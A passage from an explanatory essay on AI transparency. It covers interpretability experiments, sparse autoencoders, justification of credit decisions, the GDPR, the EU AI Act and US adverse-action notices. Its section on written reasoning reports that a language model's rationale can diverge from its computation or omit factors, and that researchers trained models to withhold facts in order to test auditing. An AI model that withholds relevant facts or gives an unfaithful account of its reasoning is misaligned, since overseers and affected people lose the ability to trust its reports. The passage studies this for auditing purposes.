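People also use "transparency" for *disclosure*, the publication of facts about a system. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys these uses and finds that policymakers and developers often talk past each other. Forms of disclosure include the *datasheet*, which describes how a dataset came about and what it is suitable for, and the *model card*, which lists a model's intended uses and limits.

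A company can publish every weight of a large network without making it easier to follow. It can also keep a simple formula secret, as may be the case with COMPAS. Still, good disclosure may require some understanding of the model, because developers can't report limits they don't know about. Mei and colleagues point out that even experts often don't know how a network gets from its input to its output.

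Disclosing details about a system can help attackers, and too many details can overwhelm a reader. Mei and colleagues want information to be honest, understandable to the person who receives it, and relevant to that person's dealings with the system. They doubt that companies will provide this without strong norms or regulation, since a company that profits from selling user data has little reason to be open about it.

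### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

Transparency should help people who work with a model, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment.

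The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and in a fifth group without a model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model went through three steps for each of twelve more:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
2. Look at the model's prediction.
3. Estimate the actual price.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions much better than the other groups. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower, by a rough calculation from the published test statistic, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between people. But people who saw all eight weights did worse than every other group, including those who saw no weights.

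Being better able to simulate the model did not lead people to use its predictions better. On ordinary apartments, people shown the model with two visible weights gave price estimates no closer to its predictions than people shown the model with eight hidden weights (p = 0.5). People in all four groups made larger errors than the model, so they would have done better by copying it, but they still did better than people without a model.

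The last two apartments tested whether people notice large mistakes. The models add $350,000 for each bathroom, so they put a very high price on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without a model priced it lower. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights gave less accurate price estimates, but there was no significant difference in how far the two groups departed from the prediction.

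The later experiments changed the design to find out why this happened:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

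The third experiment also measured people's use of the predictions in another way, as the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,300,000 and moves to $1,100,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the model with two visible weights and the one with eight hidden weights, nor did it change significantly when the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a human expert.

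Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible weights gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. When the warning pointed it out, showing the weights no longer did harm. But people may instead accept a prediction more readily when they can see how it was calculated, and a warning would counter that too. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

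The researchers themselves could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose the test apartments accordingly. So visible weights can help someone who has time to look for faults, even if they don't help with pricing one apartment after another. The participants were laypeople using one kind of model, and experts might have responded differently.

### Other experiments with simple models

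In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) analysed the answers of 930 people who worked through three small models by hand. One was a neural network with only three hidden units, and worksheets guided people through the arithmetic. Participants first calculated a model's output, then said what it would be after a small change to one input. Both answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

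| Model | Correct output | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Logistic regression was not significantly easier to calculate than the tiny network, perhaps because the worksheets were so similar. It was easier than the network when an input changed. In a linear model, a person only has to multiply the change by one weight and adjust the total, while in the network the change can pass through several units. For the network, people's answers about the changed input were not significantly better than guessing, and some people took over half an hour to calculate its output.

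Even experts have trouble with the S-shaped curve in logistic regression, which means that the same weight can affect some people's probabilities more than others'. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) showed 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan the weights of logistic models with two inputs. Many could tell from a weight's sign whether the output would rise or fall, but when asked by how much, they most often answered "don't know".

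When a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, replaced the curve, participants' success rate on the size of the change was 23 to 50 percentage points higher. Participants didn't know what kind of model they were looking at, so the study tests what people can learn from the weights without the formula. The straight line hardly reduced accuracy on credit data, but it turns risks below about 7% or above about 93% into certainties, which a lender may not want.

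A simple model doesn't necessarily help people judge its accuracy. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people bar charts of the inputs' importance and asked which of two models for Airbnb prices was more accurate. With other factors equal, charts from ridge regression, a linear model, helped most, but on data with extra, sparsely filled inputs they helped least. Overall, people who saw these charts were right 51% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw charts of random numbers. The number of inputs shown had no clear effect. A person can know what a model will predict without knowing whether it will be right, so this finding is consistent with the result on simulation.

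Studies of additive models have found similarly modest effects. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and showed about half of them the curves of a model with six inputs. Among those who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 64% did so after seeing the curves and 60% without them, not a significant difference. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes raised the share who relied on the model from 51% to 74%. People who saw the curves had slightly lower errors (109 bikes against 116), but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting such a small effect would take about 1,300 people.

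*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its 42 participants studied plots of a model with known weaknesses, and their predictions had an average error of 99, compared with 121 for the model. However, both groups had the plots, so comparing the groups can't show how much of the improvement came from the plots.

### Readable directions inside large networks

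If a language model uses 100 billion weights to produce one piece of a word, a person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to repeat the calculation. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that no inherently interpretable version of such models is known. Many researchers therefore aim for decomposability by looking for parts of a network that have a meaning. Of the 617 explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 31% dealt with concepts, 19% with internal mechanisms and 18% with feature attribution, with some overlap.

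Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this research to the 1980s. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges and deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Others then found single units in text networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets. But many units respond to several unrelated concepts. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) explains this with the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction.

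A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. Researchers read a feature by computing the weighted sum of the units' values, as a linear model does with its inputs. Suppose a layer has two units, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the units have the values 1 and 0, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Only the first reading is positive, so the readings identify the first feature. But the first unit responds to all three features, so no single label would fit it.

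If the first two features are present together, the units have the values 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two features gives a reading of only 0.5. The arrangement works well only if few features are present at once.

Researchers who have labelled examples can find a concept's direction by fitting a linear model, called a *probe*, that predicts the concept from a layer's values. A probe can mislead as other linear models can, for instance by putting weight on a unit that only cancels noise. It may also find a concept that the network doesn't use.

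A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It converts a layer's values h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original values from that list. Its training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the number of active features small. People can then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers were using this method on networks with billions of weights by mid-2024.

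Researchers test a feature's label by changing the feature's strength and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such experiments as essential. If the experiments show which features affect which others, researchers can describe part of the model's computation as a *circuit*, a network of causes and effects among features.

Barez and colleagues list several ways sparse autoencoders fail. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A general feature can split into several narrow ones, or fail to activate on some cases that narrower features cover. Retraining from a different random start can produce different features, so a set of labels may be only one of several possible descriptions of the network.

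*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) expressed the hope that auditors would find rare but serious errors more successfully by examining a network's internals than by testing its behaviour. Results from 2026 give this hope limited support. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues, described earlier, tools that use internals helped little or not at all. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

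### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to follow than its internals. But *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a written rationale can sound plausible without matching the model's computation. Mei and colleagues warn that it can also contain invented content.

Training can cause this mismatch. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model learned to explain them by imitating human players' explanations. This training favoured explanations that sounded human, whether or not they described what had determined the action. Training can also teach a model to withhold relevant facts, and Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained the models they tested to do so.

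It also matters whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so steps written before the answer can influence it. An explanation written afterwards is at best an accurate reconstruction. Even steps written first may leave out part of the work, because the network can do some of it in its layers while producing each piece of text. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, the steps it does write may play no part in its answer.

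Researchers can check this by replacing a written step with a false one. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. They can also change the question. Suppose a language model assesses loan applications, and in repeated runs it approves an application under one first name and refuses it under another. If its written reasoning mentions only income and missed payments, it leaves out something that affected the decision. Such a test can reveal an omission, but it can't prove the reasoning is complete, because it covers only the changes that someone thought to try.

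## Justification and the reasons owed to people affected by a decision

Someone refused a loan may understand exactly how the model works and still want to know whether the refusal was justified. To justify it, the lender has to show that it was warranted under a norm that people can state and dispute, such as a law, a lending policy or a principle of fair treatment.

A weighted sum can apply a bad rule as easily as a neural network can, so a simple model does not guarantee that a decision is justified. But the form of the model does affect what a lender can truthfully tell an applicant. European and American law both require lenders to explain many automated refusals, but leave them considerable choice among true explanations.

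### True explanations of bad decisions, and good reasons the model never used

Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan because their file shows a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender gives a true explanation when it says the model refused the loan because of a missed payment on record. But the refusal is still a mistake under the lender's own policy of holding people responsible for their own debts.

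The rule itself can also be at fault. Model N ignores missed payments once someone has lived at an address for five years, so it treats people with identical payment records differently. The lender may be able to describe this rule perfectly but have no good reason for it.

A good justification for a decision can also fail to describe how the model reached it. A model might refuse a loan applicant because of their postcode. A loan officer reads the file and finds that the applicant's existing debts take up nearly all their income, so any responsible lender would have refused. The debts justify the refusal, but the model had no information about them. If the lender tells the applicant that the debts caused the model's refusal, the applicant may pay them off, apply again and be refused again.

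In *Beyond Explainability* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish explanations, which are descriptive and intrinsic (they depend only on the system), from justifications, which are normative and extrinsic (they refer to a standard outside it). In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), they add that anyone who claims a result is good needs an independent norm and evidence that the norm applies to the case. Someone who contests a decision claims that it violates a norm. In the mistaken-identity case, the norm is sound but the evidence is wrong. Under N, an applicant could challenge the norm.

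### Philosophical accounts of what people are owed

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to explanation on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their own interests to institutions that make decisions about them. People who know the rules can plan around them, point out mistakes and hold someone responsible. The applicant can plan after learning that a fifth year at the address would be enough, and can correct the file after learning that it wrongly lists a missed payment. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to explain why they have their rules, which requires more than a description of the model.

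Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò (2021) propose a more impersonal standard in *Transparency as Design Publicity*. Under *design publicity*, a lender would publish its model's goal, how it measures success, how well the model does by that measure, and the evidence for this. For example, the lender might aim to approve people who will repay, count a loan as repaid if the borrower doesn't default within two years, and publish its error rates for each group of applicants.

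Loi and colleagues argue that if the goal and the level of performance are justifiable and the lender uses the model consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even those based on wrong predictions. They borrow this idea from John Rawls's account of procedural justice, in which a fair procedure can make its outcomes fair. They also warn that counterfactual explanations can mislead the public about a model's normative features.

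Design publicity works as well for a large neural network as for L, since nobody has to follow the calculation. It helps someone who asks whether the lender should use the model at all, but it does much less for the applicant whose record includes another person's missed payment, who needs to see what information the lender used in this case. Consistent use of the model doesn't settle the complaint about N either, unless the published goals include treating equal payment records equally.

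### What a lender can say under L and N

A lender can give the applicant counterfactuals or a ranked list of reasons. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change. The applicant, who has an income of 30,000, one missed payment and four years at the address, scores −0.9 under both models:

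| Change to the application | Score under L | Score under N |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.1 (approval) | 0.1 (approval) |
| 22,500 more income | 0.0 (approval) | 0.0 (approval) |
| One more year at the address | −0.8 (refusal) | 0.2 (approval) |

The easiest way to get the loan is to clear the missed payment from the record under L, and to wait a year under N. A lender using N could truthfully mention only the 22,500, which would leave the applicant with a far harder task than necessary.

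Ranking the reasons leaves even more room for choice. The earlier calculations for N gave three correct rankings, each with a different reason first. Shapley values put years at address first if the lender compares the applicant with someone who has six years at their address, and missed payments first if that person has only three. Changing one input at a time, starting from the person with six years, puts income first.

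None of this identifies a single reason for the refusal. Under N, the missed payment and the short residence caused it together. The lender would have approved the loan if either had been absent, and nothing in the model makes one more of a reason than the other. A sufficient reason doesn't help, because a large enough change to any of the three inputs would reverse the refusal, so only the whole application guarantees it.

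Which statement to give therefore depends on what the applicant wants to do. Someone who did miss the payment can't undo it and should be told about the extra year at their address, although whether waiting would make them more likely to repay is a separate causal question. Someone who never missed a payment should be told that their record shows one. For an applicant who wants to contest the policy, the most useful statement is that a missed payment counts only against people with under five years at their address, because they can then ask the lender to defend that rule.

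N has a single interaction, so its rule fits into one sentence. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs may have no rule that short. The lender must then choose among many true statements about the case, and the applicant can't see what the lender left out.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

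The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached only in a recital, an introductory paragraph without binding force. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) describe the long dispute over what this means in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR creates a right to explanation. Wachter and others replied that the binding articles were clear enough without the recital, and that those articles create at most a right to learn how a system works in general.

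In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which made the refusal incomprehensible. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this information was inadequate. The company provided nothing more, and the case eventually reached the Court of Justice.

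In February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian ruling, the Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a form the person can understand, even if the model is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. However, a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

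An expert appointed by the Vienna court had asked for much more, including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also asked for other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that CK could check the calculation. An explanation that meets the Court's standard is easier to read than this material but harder to verify.

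A lender can satisfy both with a small linear model. L's three weights, its constant and the applicant's data fit on a few lines, and the applicant can redo the sum. A large network's formula would be useless to the applicant, who would have to take a readable summary on trust.

A company can't refuse a person access to information just because its formula is a trade secret. It must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow this.

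The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions made solely by automated means, though the EU Court of Justice read that condition broadly in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR doesn't define when a refusal is justified. It entitles people to an explanation so that they can contest the decision, but the standards for judging that decision have to come from elsewhere, such as discrimination law or the contract.

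### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, *Article 86*, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, gives the affected person a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses, listed in Annex III, include credit assessment.

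The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may therefore add little to the GDPR. It could still matter when a loan officer makes the final decision and gives the model's score only moderate weight, because the GDPR right may not cover that case.

The date when people can start using Article 86 is less clear than it seems. The article is in the part of the Act that began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) had given consumers. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the Act's general start date as unchanged.

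But the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is among those postponed, and it now applies from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that its credit model is not yet legally high-risk, so nobody can invoke Article 86 against it. The amending regulation also keeps an exemption for systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply. The Act covers their operators only if the design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. On a plain reading, a private lender that introduces a model before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to give explanations under Article 86.

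In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines that would make explanations actionable and connect them to enforcement and redress. Without that connection, an applicant could receive a clear explanation of an unfair refusal and have no practical way to reverse it.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must state its specific, principal reasons in an *adverse-action notice*. The lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

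The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal one, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, the lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant refused under N could therefore receive a lawful notice that lists length of residence and payment record, and never learn that one more year would be enough.

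The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are also acceptable if they give similar results.

The two comparisons can produce different notices even for a linear model. Suppose people who just pass under L have on average an income of 35,000, no missed payments and three years at their address, while all applicants average 70,000, 0.2 missed payments and six years:

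| Comparison under L | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 | Missed payments |
| All applicants | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | Income |

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in linear and additive models. In N, the points for a missed payment depend on another factor, so the lender must first decide how to divide the interaction between the two factors. That decision can change which reason comes first.

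Chung and colleagues read the American rule as prohibiting any black box that doesn't let a lender isolate the main factors. A lender can always get some factors from a post-hoc method, so this is less restrictive than it sounds. It is harder to tell whether those factors are the main ones, and different methods can disagree about that.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are, and can't excuse a failure to do so by saying their technology is too opaque to understand. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender may not tick the closest item on the standard sample form if that item doesn't reflect the actual reason. Circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which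 makes an exception for complex models.

### Explanations from a party with an interest in the answer

A lender that has to defend a refusal is not a neutral source of information about it. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this makes post-hoc methods unsuitable for the legal duties above. Their argument has roughly four steps:

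1. Most situations in which the law demands an explanation are adversarial, because the party that explains and the party that receives the explanation have opposing interests.
2. Post-hoc explanations of realistic models are ambiguous. Different methods, settings and baselines give different results, and there is no agreed correct answer to compare them with.
3. The party that explains makes these choices, and can make them in its own favour.
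4. The recipient therefore can't rely on the explanation to find out whether the decision was wrong.

Suppose a lender using N worries that years at address will attract attention as a proxy for recent migration. It can compare the applicant with someone who has lived at their address for three years. Its notice then lists missed payments and income, and years at address appears to help the applicant. Every number is correct, so the applicant can't accuse the lender of lying.

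Bordt and colleagues don't object to post-hoc methods in cooperative settings, such as when a developer looks for faults in their own model, because nobody there gains from a misleading result. They recommend that lawmakers say more precisely what they want explanations to achieve, since other mechanisms may achieve it better.

One reply is that some explanations can be checked. If a lender says that one more year would have led to approval, running the model once shows whether this is true, and the lender may have to answer for the claim if the applicant returns a year later. A Shapley value of −0.7 can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict the effect of any one change. This is a good reply to the worry about false statements, but the lender can still choose the least revealing of several true counterfactuals.

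Regulators could prescribe the explanation method and the comparison group, which would prevent a lender from picking a convenient baseline after refusing an applicant. Regulation B's commentary gives partial guidance but accepts more than one method. Even with a prescribed method, a lender could choose its model with the required explanation in mind. In the lending study by Blattner and colleagues, the regulator's choice of which summary to request mattered a great deal.

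An interpretable model further limits how much the lender can slant its explanation. The lender can rank L's reasons in a self-serving order, as the two American comparisons show, but if it also discloses the weights, the applicant can redo the calculation with any baseline. The applicant still has to trust that the lender used the published formula. That trust can be misplaced, as in CK's case, where the information the company provided didn't fit the decision.

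The strongest protection is access for someone without a stake in the result. The Court of Justice lets an authority or a court see what a company keeps from the applicant. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also allow public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law to obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities. But an examiner who can run the model on any case hardly needs the lender's own explanation, which partly supports Bordt and colleagues' point. The applicant still needs some explanation to know whether a complaint is worthwhile.

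Chung and colleagues have a related worry that companies will meet legal thresholds with explanations that have little scientific value, reducing the duty to explain to a formality.

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Few studies test the step from explanation to successful challenge. Most measure how people feel about a process, or how well they understand it.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mireia Yurrita, Tim Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether it included explanations, human oversight and an opportunity to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel more fairly informed, and the opportunity to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The two benefits were separate, so the results don't suggest that a lender can offer explanations in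 place of an appeal. However, the participants were judging a scenario rather than a decision about their own loan.

*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use. The algorithm would have sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work, using facts such as gender, age and citizenship. Each participant received an explanation of the whole process as a text, a conversation or an interactive display. Afterwards, participants could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, and those who understood it better could do so in more detail. Everyone received an explanation, so the study can't show how much better they did than people without one.

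The algorithm also shows that a true explanation of a model's weights may not settle whether they are justified. Being a woman or a foreign national lowered a person's predicted chances, which looks like discrimination. But a lower prediction could in theory bring more support, so the same weights might help people whom employers treat unfairly. Critics argued that in practice the classification could lead to worse treatment for these people. Whether the weights are justified depends on how the agency treats each group and what it owes them.

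Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) studied appeals in a large online experiment, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. Participants responded to a social media platform's decision to remove content, and were given one of several forms of appeal or none. No form of appeal made the process seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having none, or made people feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision itself, and also to the platform's goals, its inconsistency and its use of automation. Explaining which inputs affected the decision would answer only part of such a complaint.

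None of these experiments measured whether explanations help get wrong decisions corrected. A direct test would take a group of refused applicants, including some whose refusals are known to be mistaken, and give explanations to a random half. It would then compare how many mistaken and correct refusals were overturned in each half. If explanations only encouraged more people to appeal, both kinds of refusal would be overturned more often, but if they helped people recognise errors, the increase would be mostly among the mistaken refusals.
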